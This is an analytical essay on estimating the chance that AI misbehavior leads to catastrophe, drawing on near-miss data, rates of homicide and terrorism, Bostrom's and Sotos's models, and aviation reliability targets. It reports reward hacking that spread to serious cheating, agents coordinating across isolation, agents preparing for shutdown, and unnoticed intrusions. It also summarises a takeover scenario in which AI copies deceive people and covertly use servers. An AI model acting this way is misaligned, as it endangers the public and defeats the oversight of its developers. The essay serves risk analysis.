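If a share s of serious failures have the same causes as minor ones, and a program reduces those causes by a fraction r, serious failures fall by s × r. Suppose a developer cuts minor failures by 90%. If 30% of serious failures have the same causes, serious failures fall by 27%. If none do, serious failures don't fall at all, even though the developer records far fewer incidents.

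The best evidence in Heinrich's favor comes from mining. *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) followed 27,446 American mines from 2000 to 2012 to test whether one year's incidents predicted a death in the next. Mines that had a death the following year averaged 1.21 near misses (reportable incidents without injury) per 200,000 hours of work, compared with 0.18 at other mines. The ratio was much smaller for injuries that led to lost working days, at 3.62 to 1.70.

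This pattern also held up better when Yorio and Moore accounted for the size of each mine and its other incidents. Each extra near miss still raised the odds of a death the following year by about 2%, whereas injuries with lost days had no clear effect. Near misses could therefore be more informative than these injuries, even though they hurt nobody. About three quarters of the near misses were unplanned falls of rock from a roof or face, which could easily have killed someone standing underneath. However, they found no fixed ratio and concluded only that fewer small incidents should mean fewer deaths, though by an unknown proportion.

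An AI developer should therefore look for the equivalent of a roof fall, which a severity rating can hide. An agent that writes a clumsy summary and an agent that obtains an administrator's password but does nothing with it could both be rated "negligible". The type of behavior is more informative than the rating. In the collection of user reports, 237 (6.6%) involve unauthorized access and 49 (1.4%) involve misused credentials. Some of those incidents may have done no damage, but they are still better candidates for near misses than a deleted draft.

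Experimental evidence also suggests that minor and serious misbehavior can share a cause in AI. *Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises* describes a test with 8,993 tasks in which a model could often raise its score by doing something forbidden. The researchers trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to cheat on tasks where cheating did only minor harm, such as giving a bad weather forecast that left someone in the rain. After this training, its rate of successful cheating on tasks where cheating required serious harm, such as forging an eviction notice, rose from 28% to 78%.

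The experiment shows that training a model to cheat in small ways can make it cheat in serious ones, but the setting was artificial. Another model wrote all the tasks, the prompts explained how the reward would work, and GPT-4.1 answered once, without carrying anything out. Real training may have a similar effect. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that models that learned to reward hack in its own coding environments also became misaligned in unrelated ways. Many minor failures have ordinary causes, such as a misread instruction, and are much less likely to be a sign of anything worse.

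The Hugging Face attack followed a near miss two months earlier, when an agent left the first note in OpenAI's package store. The note would have counted as negligible on any scale of harm, but it showed that supposedly isolated agents could reach one another.

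## Rare dangerous people in human populations

The world has about 8.2 billion people. Suppose one in a million would kill on an enormous scale if they had the means. Then about 8,200 such people are alive now, and civilization has survived them. A reader might reasonably ask why anyone should worry about an AI misbehaving in 2,500 calls a day.

The answer depends on why those 8,200 people haven't done more damage. They may fear punishment, be unable to find the helpers they need, or lack the skill and weapons. If fear and other restraints were the main reason, similar restraints might work on AI, but if people mainly lacked the means, the human record is little reassurance about AI systems that have them.

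### How often people kill

Almost any adult is capable of killing someone, so homicide shows how often people do serious harm when lack of skill doesn't stop them. The global rate in 2021 was 5.8 victims per 100,000 people, according to the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime press release *Fifty-two people lost their lives to homicide globally every hour in 2021*. Fifty-two an hour is about 456,000 a year, more than armed conflict and terrorism killed combined, according to Global Issues' *Homicide a bigger killer than armed conflict and terrorism combined* (2023). If each killer had one victim, about one person in 17,000 killed someone that year, which is 58 times the assumed rate of one in a million.

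Policing, wealth, customs and access to weapons all plausibly affect homicide rates. UNODC's *Global Study on Homicide 2023* gives 15.0 victims per 100,000 people in the Americas and 2.2 in Europe, a nearly sevenfold difference. But Europe still has about 18,000 victims a year, 4% of the world total. Some societies have made killing much rarer, but neither region has come close to stopping it. Humanity survives this partly because a typical homicide has one victim.

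Airline pilots are carefully selected, but in March 2015 the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525 locked the captain out of the cockpit and deliberately flew into a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The causes of some similar crashes are disputed, so any estimate of the rate is rough. Suppose one such crash happens every five years, and airlines operate 30 million flights a year and employ 300,000 pilots (all assumed round numbers). The rate is then one in 150 million per flight, or one in 1.5 million per pilot per year. The rate per flight is a hundred times lower only because these numbers imply an average of 100 flights per pilot per year.

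Pilots already have the skill and access that most would-be mass killers lack, so other things must keep this rate low. Medical checks and a second pilot probably help, and very few people want to die this way. But safeguards can conflict, as when the locked cockpit door meant to stop hijackers kept the captain out.

### Deaths in terrorist attacks

Terrorist attacks give some idea of how many strangers people manage to kill when they want to. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) analyzed more than 28,000 attacks worldwide between 1968 and 2006. The 9,101 attacks that killed at least one person killed 4.35 people on average, and the deadliest, in New York on September 11, 2001, killed 2,749.

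The severity of attacks that kill at least 12 people follows a power law with a tail exponent α of about 1.38. (Clauset and colleagues give 2.38, the exponent of the density, which is one higher.) Under the fitted curve, the expected number of attacks as deadly as the one in New York is 0.3 in 38 years. The one that occurred was therefore bad luck, but it fits the same pattern as the smaller attacks.

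Extending the curve to a million deaths gives one attack of that size every 430,000 years. Varying the exponent by two standard errors in either direction gives a range of 110,000 to 1.7 million years. But this extrapolation assumes that attackers' weapons stay much the same, and almost 90% of the attacks that hurt or killed anyone involved guns or explosives. The table shows how much the weapon matters, with the injured included in the casualty figures.

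| Weapon | Attacks with casualties | Mean casualties | Most casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knives | 254 | 2.4 | 107 |
| Firearms | 4,603 | 4.1 | 1,058 |
| Explosives | 4,869 | 18.9 | 5,213 |
| Chemical or biological | 19 | 274 | 5,012 |

The mean for chemical and biological weapons comes almost entirely from one attack, the release of the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway. Without it, the mean falls from 274 to 11, and Clauset and colleagues say the attack's recorded number of casualties is too high. The fitted exponents are just as unreliable. Nineteen attacks are far too few to support the forecast that these exponents imply, which is that a chemical or biological attack has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing more than a million casualties, compared with one in 42 million for explosives.

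Clauset (2009) notes in *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* that the power law holds separately for different weapons and levels of economic development, but not for individual regions or tactics. The original analysis also treats attacks as independent, which its authors call an idealization. Their database counts September 11 as three attacks, although one plot was behind all three.

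Clauset and colleagues also found that a model designed to predict the number of attacks in a country, from features such as its income and form of government, could not predict how many people an attack would kill. Its highest prediction for any single attack was under ten deaths.

### A cult with money and scientists

Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult behind the Tokyo attack, had the desire and the money to kill on a large scale. Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* names it and Al-Qaeda as well-resourced groups that sought nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them.

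On March 20, 1995, members of the Aum Shinrikyo cult released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing about a dozen people. Clauset and Young's *Scale Invariance in Global Terrorism* puts the number killed or injured at over 5,000, but the 2007 paper says such figures are too high. Two years before the subway attack, the cult sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo, but it used a strain meant for animal vaccines, and there were no known infections.

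Aum had intent, money, laboratories and trained scientists, but it lacked practical skill. If an AI could supply that skill, a group like this would no longer need to find it among its members. Aum and Al-Qaeda both failed to obtain a weapon capable of killing millions, but that is not strong evidence that such groups always fail. If each had had an independent 50% chance of success, there would still have been a 25% chance that both failed.

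### The apocalyptic residual

Bostrom's argument starts from a thought experiment, from which he concludes that "We were lucky that making nukes turned out to be hard." Making a nuclear bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. In the thought experiment, anyone could make one from a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Bostrom expects that many cities would then be destroyed by extortionists, nihilists, people seeking revenge and people who just wanted to see what would happen.

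He calls the people who would act in ways that destroy civilization, even at high cost to themselves, the "apocalyptic residual". He hypothesizes that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless at least one of three present conditions changes: states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from acting illegally, no institution can reliably solve global problems, and people's motives vary widely. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts for over a decade.

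A more destructive weapon can threaten civilization even if it is harder to make. Bostrom imagines a world where five semi-skilled people could build one bulky, low-yield nuclear bomb in a year. Most cities would probably survive. If the same team could instead make a pathogen that kills billions after a single release, he thinks civilization would probably fall within a few years. The number of willing people is the same in both cases, but with the pathogen only one group has to succeed.

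A rare motive therefore protects people well only when few have the means to act on it. Bostrom says that a handful of people able to launch a nuclear first strike would not be so alarming if only one in a million people with that ability would choose to do so. With five such people, the chance that any of them would do it is one in 200,000, while with five million, the expected number who would do it is five.

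The share of people willing to destroy everything might be one in a trillion, so the law of large numbers doesn't guarantee that somebody would do it. There may also be no technology of this kind. Bostrom considers his hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

### Sotos's model

The physician John Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, turns this worry into a formula. Let E be the number of people or other actors who hold a means of ending civilization, and P the probability that any one of them uses it in a given year. If they act independently and the first use ends civilization, then:

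chance of surviving y years = (1 − P)^(E × y)

This is the formula for the chance that many calls all pass, with E × y in place of the number of calls. The median survival time is about 0.7/(E × P) years.

In one of Sotos's examples, a biotechnological advance gives 10,000 people the power to end civilization, and each has a one-in-10-million chance of using it in a given year. The total risk is then 10,000 × 0.0000001, or one in 1,000 a year. Civilization has a 1% chance of ending within ten years and a 50% chance of ending within about 690 years. If the number of people with this power grew by 2% a year, the chance would reach 50% in 135 years.

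If a million people held the technology, each would have to be a hundred times less likely to use it for the risk to stay the same. Sotos doubts that human nature allows a rate as low as one in a billion. He thinks a million holders is conceivable if hospitals one day employ people to engineer viruses for individual patients.

To estimate how many people might be able to use such a technology, Sotos counted authors in PubMed, a database of medical research. About 1.56 million names appeared on papers about genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015, and about 180,000 of them appeared on five or more. But Sotos defines a holder as someone able to both build and release a weapon, which is very different from writing papers. He puts the current number of holders at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia. His values for P, which matter just as much, don't come from data.

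Sotos's result depends heavily on the assumption that one attack ends civilization. He describes an earlier model by Cooper (2013) in which ten billion people each have a one-in-10-million chance a year of releasing a pathogen that kills half the population on average. In that model, humanity lasts a mean of 8,000 years. With the same population and probability, Sotos's formula gives a mean of less than nine hours. Cooper was modeling near-extinction and Sotos the end of technical civilization, but most of the gap must come from the fact that humanity can survive attacks in Cooper's model. Each attack in that model also leaves fewer potential attackers.

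Another objection is that people would develop defenses. Sotos replies that each new kind of attack may need its own defense, and that a vaccine is useless until people have manufactured and distributed it. In his example, if there were a million possible attacks and each took a year to counter, civilization would be exposed for a million years. But some defenses, such as filtering indoor air, work against many pathogens at once.

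Sotos also argues that his results are a best case for a given average P, because variation in P would shorten survival. That is true if some holders are more dangerous than others, but uncertainty about the risk from all holders together makes long survival more likely. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the total risk is 1% a year and a 90% chance that it is zero. The average is still one in 1,000 a year, but the chance of surviving 1,000 years is 90%, compared with 37% in the original example. Over ten years, the chance of survival is about 99% in both cases. Copies of one AI model are closer to the case of shared uncertainty, because they may all have a dangerous flaw or all be free of it.

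In this model, human survival so far is only weak evidence about the risk. No one has ended civilization in the roughly 80 years since the first nuclear weapons. By the rule of three, this puts the total risk, E × P, below about 4% a year. With two holders, P could be almost 2% a year for each. The record is even weaker evidence than this suggests, because if someone had ended civilization, nobody would be here to record it. We also can't use it to estimate P for a civilization-ending technology with 10,000 holders, because none has existed.

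### People and AI instances compared

Sotos notes that machine intelligences with the relevant technology could also count towards E. But AI instances differ from people in several ways that affect the risk.

| Factor | People | Instances of one AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 8.2 billion, changing slowly | Depends on hardware and demand, and can grow quickly |
| Speed | Years to learn, hours or more to act | Much faster at reading and writing, but physical work still takes time |
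| Skill | Varies, and dangerous skills are rare | Nearly the same in every copy |
| Correlation | Mostly separate motives, except in groups such as gangs and cults | Shared weights, and often shared instructions |
| Deterrence | Prison, death, disgrace | No prison, and an uncertain response to the threat of shutdown |
| Accomplices | Hard to find, and may go to the police | Other copies may cooperate |
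| Life span | Decades | One run, unless notes or later runs continue the work |
| Legal standing | Can own property and sign contracts | Needs a person or company to do so |

The two figures are hard to compare because 8,200 is a number of people and 2,500 is a number of calls. If a call lasts ten seconds (assumed), ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily calls mean that only about 290,000 instances are running at any moment. The 2,500 misbehaving calls last seven hours in total, less than half of one person's waking day. Even if a model did in a second what takes a person a minute, those calls would do about as much work as 52 people in an eight-hour day. The 8,200 people would have decades to plan. By this comparison, AI is the safer of the two in ordinary chat, though long agent runs narrow the gap.

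The rarity of skill reduces the risk from dangerous people. The 180,000 frequent authors in Sotos's count are about one person in 46,000. If a dangerous disposition were equally common among them, the 8,200 dangerous people would include an average of 0.18 such authors, with an 84% chance of including none. For people, the one-in-a-million chance of having the disposition is multiplied by the small chance of having the skill. Copies of a capable model already have the skill, although they may still lack access.

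The need for accomplices also protects people. Bostrom's hypothetical weapon requires a team of five. If we assume that each dangerous person knows 1,000 others and that dispositions are independent, the chance of knowing four like-minded people is about one in 24 trillion. Groups still form because leaders recruit and persuade people, as Aum's did. UNODC links 22% of homicides to organized crime and gangs, and notes that competition between these groups can cause sudden increases in killing. But a person has to find recruits, while a misbehaving AI instance may have thousands of copies with the same training. Copies joined forces in the attack on Hugging Face.

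Holden Karnofsky makes the best-known argument about large numbers of AI copies in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. He estimates that the computing power used to train the first human-level AI could also run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each, a number equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. He argues that these copies could earn money, recruit human allies, develop weapons and overpower humanity even if none were more intelligent than a person.

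Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument that the copies coordinate against people, and leaves the reasons to later posts. This coordination makes his scenario very different from a rare independent failure. If one in a million of 300 million copies (an assumed number) turned against people independently, there would be 300 of them, surrounded by copies that had not. An attack by most of the population would need a common cause, such as a flaw in training.

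Deterrence may matter less for AI, but nobody knows by how much. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace of AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, points out that particularly evil people mostly don't do anything too terrible, because it isn't in their interests. Deterrence works only on people with something to lose, and the Germanwings co-pilot had accepted his own death. Grace also expects incentives to work on a narrower range of values as systems become more capable. Agents may respond to the threat of shutdown by preparing for it, as those on the German wiki apparently did.

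Grace's argument about legal standing is stronger. She compares a Stone Age genius, who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, with an average American today, who can order drinks from across the oceans. Most of a person's power comes from society, through money, rights, allies and the trust of others. An AI system may have none of these, and its owner normally receives the proceeds of its work. Karnofsky replies that AI systems could persuade, deceive or threaten people into renting property and servers for them. They could, but any of those people might tell others about it.

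### Controls that work only on AI

Developers have forms of control over AI that no free society has over its citizens. Bostrom describes how a "high-tech panopticon" might stop lone individuals from destroying civilization. Everyone would wear a "freedom tag", and "freedom officers" would watch them. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis (Nick Bostrom's new paper)*, a forum post about a draft, treats this as an extreme hypothetical and raises the concern that people will report it as a recommendation. Developers already commonly record every action an AI agent takes. This raises few of the same objections, though the records can contain users' private data.

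AI models are also much easier to test than people. A psychological test that was 99% accurate, if given to everyone in the world, would identify 8,118 of the 8,200 dangerous people but also flag 82 million harmless ones. Only about one in 10,000 of those flagged would be dangerous, so no one could justify locking them all up. By contrast, a developer can put the same model in the same tempting situation thousands of times, and the results apply to every copy in that situation. If the developer finds a flaw, it can retrain or withdraw the model instead of dealing with each copy separately.

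AI instances also depend on computers that other people own and can switch off. Karnofsky accepts that this would make a takeover harder, but thinks a large population of AI systems could find a way around it. For instance, they might appear to be doing a company's work while using its servers for their own purposes. He describes his appendix on how they could do this as speculative. The AI systems would have to hide a large operation from the computers' owners and from any AI systems still working for those owners.

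Whoever runs the model has these controls. They are strongest when one company hosts every copy, and much weaker for open-weight models, which anyone can download, because the developer can't recall those copies or read their logs. Even a company that hosts every copy may misread an alert or fail to stop a run.

### What human survival shows

On one reading, human history shows that societies can manage rare dangerous people. Clauset and colleagues found that the frequency of the most severe terrorist attacks hardly changed over about thirty years, despite new technology and the end of the Cold War. Grace similarly argues that corporations pursue their own goals, have abilities far beyond any individual's, and don't fully share human values, yet other organizations and governments keep the problems they cause under some control. She acknowledges that corporations are made of people, which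 may make them manageable, but says the argument for AI risk must then explain why such differences between corporations and AI matter.

The other reading is that people have survived mainly because the means of destroying civilization were scarce. This is Bostrom's view of nuclear weapons. Karnofsky regards civilization as robust, but worries that AI could be the first thing with human abilities to outnumber people and command more resources. AI Impacts summarizes another version of the argument, in which people who broadly agree today might make choices that others consider catastrophic if AI gave them much more power. A common objection is that this applies to anything that empowers people, which is a good reason not to single out AI but doesn't make the danger smaller.

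The homicide figures support the second reading for extreme harm. Nearly everyone has the means to kill one person, and about 456,000 people a year are killed despite law, conscience and self-interest. Far fewer people would kill a billion, but if the means were equally common and such acts were a million times rarer than ordinary homicide, there would still be one about every two years. Restraint has kept ordinary killing tolerably rare, but it could not have protected civilization on its own if everyone had been able to kill a billion people.

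AI will not necessarily put such a weapon in everyone's hands. Grace points out that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about 100,000 people several years, even with a genius like John von Neumann among them. If extreme harm takes an effort on that scale, a single misbehaving AI instance would be almost as powerless as a single malicious person. Grace concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern but sees no good case that catastrophe is overwhelmingly likely.

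In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) argue that existing work already answers Grace's objections or that a slightly different version of the argument for AI x-risk avoids them. One obvious change is to replace the single instance with Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of copies. The copies would supply enough labor for many Manhattan Projects, but only if they worked together and people let them continue. If five people could make a pathogen, access to a laboratory would matter much more than the number of workers.

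## The full calculation, from calls to catastrophes

A misbehavior leads to a catastrophe only if the instance has the necessary access, is capable of using it, continues for long enough, and then does harm on an enormous scale. Multiplying these conditions together gives the expected number of catastrophes a year:

yearly catastrophes = yearly calls × misbehavior rate × share with access × share capable × share persisting long enough × share ending in catastrophe

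As before, each share is conditional on the preceding factors. Persistence includes whatever a run leaves behind. The last factor covers only the most severe outcomes, meaning very many deaths or a lasting loss of human control.

### An illustrative year

The number of calls in the table is ChatGPT's reported daily volume in July 2025 multiplied by 365. The other five factors are round numbers assumed for illustration.

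| Stage | Factor | Number a year |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | | 912.5 billion |
| Misbehaviors | 1 in a million | 912,500 |
| With access | 1 in 100 | 9,125 |
| Also capable | 1 in 100 | 91 |
| Also persisting long enough | 1 in 1,000 | 0.09 |
| Ending in catastrophe | 1 in 1,000 | 0.00009 |

A system that misbehaves 2,500 times a day would therefore cause about one catastrophe every 11,000 years, which is a 0.9% chance of one in a century.

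A developer could check some of the intermediate numbers against its logs, but nobody can check the last line this way. If the developer found 900 misbehaviors a year by capable instances with access, instead of the calculated 91, the product of the first four factors would be about ten times too low.

Because the factors are conditional, changing one can change the next. Suppose the developer withdraws access from half of the 9,125 instances, all of them too weak to use it. The share with access halves to 1 in 200, but the share of those capable of using it doubles to 1 in 50, so the number of dangerous instances stays at 91. Updating only the access factor would wrongly halve the estimated risk.

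### Working backward from a target

We can use the same formula to find the misbehavior rate that a given level of risk allows. Suppose also that society will accept at most a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe each year. The last four factors multiply to one in 10 billion, so the service could have at most 10,000 misbehaviors a year, or about 27 a day. Over 912.5 billion calls, that is about one misbehavior per 91 million calls, roughly a hundredth of the original rate.

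It is feasible to show that a rate is this low. By the rule of three, it takes about 274 million independent calls without a misbehavior, and ChatGPT handled that many calls in under three hours. But the answer depends on the four later factors. If each were ten times higher, the target would allow only one misbehavior a year.

The developer could also leave the misbehavior rate alone and make any later factor 91 times smaller, for example by cutting the share with access from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 9,000. These changes have the same effect in the formula, but limiting access has a practical advantage because a developer can verify permissions directly and can only estimate a rate.

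### How uncertain the result is

Suppose each of the five assumed factors could be wrong by about a factor of ten in either direction. More precisely, let the standard deviation of each factor's error be one order of magnitude. Multiplying factors adds their logarithms, and the variances of independent errors add up, so the standard deviation of the product is:

√(1² + 1² + 1² + 1² + 1²) = √5 ≈ 2.2 orders of magnitude

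One standard deviation is a factor of about 170, so the range within one standard deviation of the central estimate runs from one catastrophe in 1.9 million years to one in 64 years. The 95% range runs from one in about 260 million years to about two a year.

Measuring the misbehavior rate perfectly would reduce the overall uncertainty only a little. The four remaining uncertain factors would still give a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, or a factor of 100. If the last factor could be wrong by a factor of 1,000, which is easy to believe, knowing the other four perfectly would still leave an uncertainty of three orders of magnitude.

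Errors partly cancel when they are independent, but not when they share a source. Someone who underestimates AI systems in general will probably set several factors too low. If every pair of errors had a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation would be 3.9 orders of magnitude, and with perfect correlation it would be five.

### Why the mean is so much higher

The figure of 0.00009 is a product of middle estimates, and the mean can be far higher. Suppose a factor is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10. The middle value on a logarithmic scale is 1 in 100, but the average is about 1 in 20, because 1 in 10 is much further above 1 in 100 than 1 in 1,000 is below it.

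For the full calculation, let the logarithm of each factor follow a bell curve centered on its value in the table, with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. No probability or share can exceed 1, so any value above 1 counts as 1. The mean of the misbehavior rate is then about 14 times its median. For the two factors of 1 in 100 the ratio is 7.7, and for the two of 1 in 1,000 it is 12. Together they make the mean about 120,000 times the product of the medians:

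| Summary of the same estimate | Result |
|---|---|
| Product of the medians | 0.00009 catastrophes a year |
| Mean | 11 catastrophes a year |
| Chance of at least one in a year | about 5% |
| Mean after one year without any | 0.02 catastrophes a year |

(Without the caps the mean would be 52 a year, partly because of impossible cases with more capable instances than misbehaving ones.)

Experience has already shown that a mean of 11 catastrophes a year is far too high. Most of that mean comes from rare combinations of high factors that would produce more than 10,000 catastrophes a year. A single year without a catastrophe practically rules out those combinations, which lowers the mean to 0.02. That is still about 200 times the product of the medians, and it applies only while the models and their uses stay much the same.

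Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, found a similar problem in estimates of extraterrestrial life. In their simplified example, nine factors multiply to give the chance of a civilization arising at a star, and each could be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Using 0.1 for all nine gives a chance of one in a billion per star, or an average of 100 civilizations in a galaxy of 100 billion stars, with practically no chance that the galaxy is empty. When they drew each factor at random from that range, 21% of galaxies were empty.

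The average number of civilizations is 100 either way, because 0.1 is the mean of each range, but the chance that there are none changes. Single values also give false confidence in the AI example, but in the opposite direction. They put the chance of a catastrophe this year at 0.009%, when the stated uncertainty implies about 5%.

### Many small guesses

The usual objection to this kind of calculation is that multiplying enough guesses can make anything look negligible. *Multiple Stage Fallacy*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, illustrates this with a forecast from August 2015. The statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him at best a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to about 2%. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four, and prediction markets gave him a 75% chance of the nomination, while Silver's figures for the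 last two stages would have given 25%.

According to the entry, a low initial forecast may have been reasonable. The likely mistake was keeping the later probabilities at 50% even after assuming Trump had already won four times. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that people also avoid probabilities close to 1, so each extra stage lowers the answer. Ten stages at 80% each multiply to 11%. He advises against using the method at all. *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a version on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that even people who know they should use conditional probabilities find it hard to update enough on a hypothetical success.

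The AI calculation could underestimate the risk by treating its stages as independent. If training for long tasks produced both the capability and the persistence, an instance that has passed the capability stage is more likely to pass the persistence stage. Raising the persistence factor from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 to account for this would raise the result to one catastrophe every 110 years.

Ignoring the conditions completely, by multiplying shares of all misbehaviors, gives a larger error. Suppose 1 in 100 misbehaviors comes from a powerful long-running agent. All of these agents have access, half are capable, and 1 in 20 persists long enough, whether or not it is capable. No other misbehaving instance has access, capability or enough persistence. Among all misbehaviors, the shares with each property are then 1 in 100, 1 in 200 and 1 in 2,000, which multiply to 1 in 40 million. The true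 share with all three is 1 in 4,000, so the simple product is 10,000 times too low.

An estimate will also be too low if it requires a stage that some routes to catastrophe skip. An agent that publishes malicious software may not need to persist, because the software spreads without it. If 1 in 100 of the 91 capable instances could do its harm this way, and 1 in 1,000 of those cases ended in catastrophe, this route alone would add 0.0009 catastrophes a year, ten times as many as the original route. A complete estimate would add up all such routes.

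Leaving out conditions is also a mistake, because it amounts to setting their probabilities to 1. Counting all 912,500 misbehaviors as catastrophes would imply thousands of catastrophes a day. Subtler versions of this mistake are common too. An author can get very different answers by choosing which outcome to break into stages. If a catastrophe requires four failures, each with a 50% probability, its probability is about 6%, but if survival requires four successes, each with a 50% probability, the probability of catastrophe is about 94%.

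Participants in a discussion reported in *A Model Based Approach to AI Existential Risk* considered this choice. They thought the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's well-known model, which multiplies the probabilities of the steps to catastrophe, leaned towards optimism. But they did not think the solution was a model that leans towards pessimism by making survival depend on many successes. A sensible check is to do the calculation both ways and see where the answers differ.

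### Repair and new failures

The calculation for the illustrative year also holds the misbehavior rate constant, although developers fix failures when they find them. If fixes halved the rate every year and traffic stayed the same, the expected number of catastrophes over all future years would be twice the first year's, or 0.00018. Without fixes, it would be 0.009 over the first century.

Software engineers have long made such repairs, and further gains become harder to achieve. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give data from tests of a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Frequent faults show up first, so testers remove them first. The remaining faults take longer to find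 and contribute less to the overall failure rate. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

Rare faults show up much sooner in an AI service because it runs so many instances at once. With 290,000 running at any moment, as in the earlier estimate for ChatGPT, a fault that appears once in 5,000 years of running would appear about 58 times a year. Seeing a fault this soon helps if its first few appearances are harmless, but not if the first one is the catastrophe. A fault that accounts for few of the failures can still cause much of the harm.

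Fixes can also introduce faults. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much less reliable a bad fix can make software, and that the only apparent way to gain confidence in a fix is to run the software for a long time without the fix causing a failure. AI companies often replace a model within months, and each new model may lose old faults and gain new ones. For example, the rate of calculator hacking roughly tripled between two versions of ChatGPT.

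The misbehavior rate can rise even without a new model, because it depends on how people use the system. Littlewood and Strigini could not find a way to convert a program's reliability in one environment into its reliability in another. An AI system's environment can change when outsiders search for inputs that trigger misbehavior. Suppose attackers find a hidden instruction that makes a model misbehave 10% of the time, and put it on web pages that the model reads in one call out of 10,000. The misbehavior rate becomes one in 100,000, ten times the original assumption.

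Growth in use can also cancel out the repairs. If each year traffic doubled and repairs halved the rate of catastrophes per call, the yearly number of catastrophes would stay the same. ChatGPT's consumer traffic has at times grown much faster than that.

### When one success is enough

A single successful attempt can cause a catastrophe, however many others fail. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 will succeed, and success is practically certain if the attempts continue indefinitely.

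The reply is that people learn from failed attempts. For this reason, a commenter on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* objects to estimating the harm from attacks by multiplying the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage. This calculation doesn't account for the fact that attacks may become more common when they are profitable, or that defenders improve their defenses when they are losing a lot of money.

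The risk depends on how quickly defenders learn from failed attempts. Suppose the first attempt has a 1% chance of success, and defenders halve that chance after each failure. Even with unlimited attempts, the chance that one ever succeeds is then only about 2%. If defenders instead reduce the chance by a tenth after each failure, the total is about 10%. If they reduce it by a hundredth, the total is about 63%, roughly the same as for 100 attempts with no learning.

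Defenders can also learn only from the failures they notice. If they notice one in ten at random, and each one they notice halves the chance that later attempts succeed, the total chance of a success rises from 2% to about 18%. The two organizations that Anthropic reached in July had not noticed Claude's intrusions. Even good defenders would have little time to respond if a common cause made many instances act on the same day.

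Learning from failed attempts therefore makes the formula overstate the risk from a long series of visible, separate attempts. It protects much less against an abrupt attack with no failed version before it.

### Numerical targets in aviation and nuclear power

Some industries set limits on the probability of disaster. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, a forum post that collects such limits, lists international nuclear benchmarks of one in 100,000 a year for damage to a reactor's core and one in a million a year for a large release of radioactivity. For US rocket launches, the limit on risk to the public as a whole is one in 10,000 per launch.

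The best-known number comes from aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) advises that a catastrophic failure condition on a large aircraft should have an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, or less. In the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), "catastrophic" means two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The limit applies to each catastrophic failure condition separately, not to the aircraft as a whole.

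British regulators derived the number in the 1960s, while certifying Concorde, by working backward from an overall accident rate:

1. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours.
2. They estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these, which gave one in 10 million.
3. They assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 possible catastrophic system failures and divided the allowance equally, which gave one in a billion for each.

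The FAA requires more than meeting the number. With narrow exceptions, it does not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe, however improbable the manufacturer calculates that failure to be. It also does not accept a calculation over relevant experience that the failure happens. The number is not a goal for the accident rate.

The aviation number can't be applied directly to AI because exposure is so different. At an assumed ten seconds per call, ChatGPT's July 2025 traffic amounts to about 2.5 billion hours of running a year. One catastrophe per billion hours would therefore mean two or three a year, each far larger than a plane crash. An AI target has to start from the tolerable number of catastrophes a year, as the backward calculation does. At this traffic, a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe per year works out to about one in 10^18 per call.

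Even the failure rate required in aviation is too low to confirm by testing. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) describes a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure is about 10 billion hours, so seeing one failure would take over a million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. For a flight computer that handles ten inputs a second, the same requirement means no more than one failure in 360 trillion inputs.

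Alternating between testing and repair doesn't avoid the problem. In one program the researchers examined, removing six bugs cut the failure rate from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1%. If that trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. They make an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs in use but can be tested very quickly. If a system received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing could demonstrate the required reliability.

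AI developers can also gather experience quickly by running many copies of a model. ChatGPT's traffic would reach 10 billion hours in about four years. But those hours would be spread across several models and would provide evidence only about harms that someone would notice.

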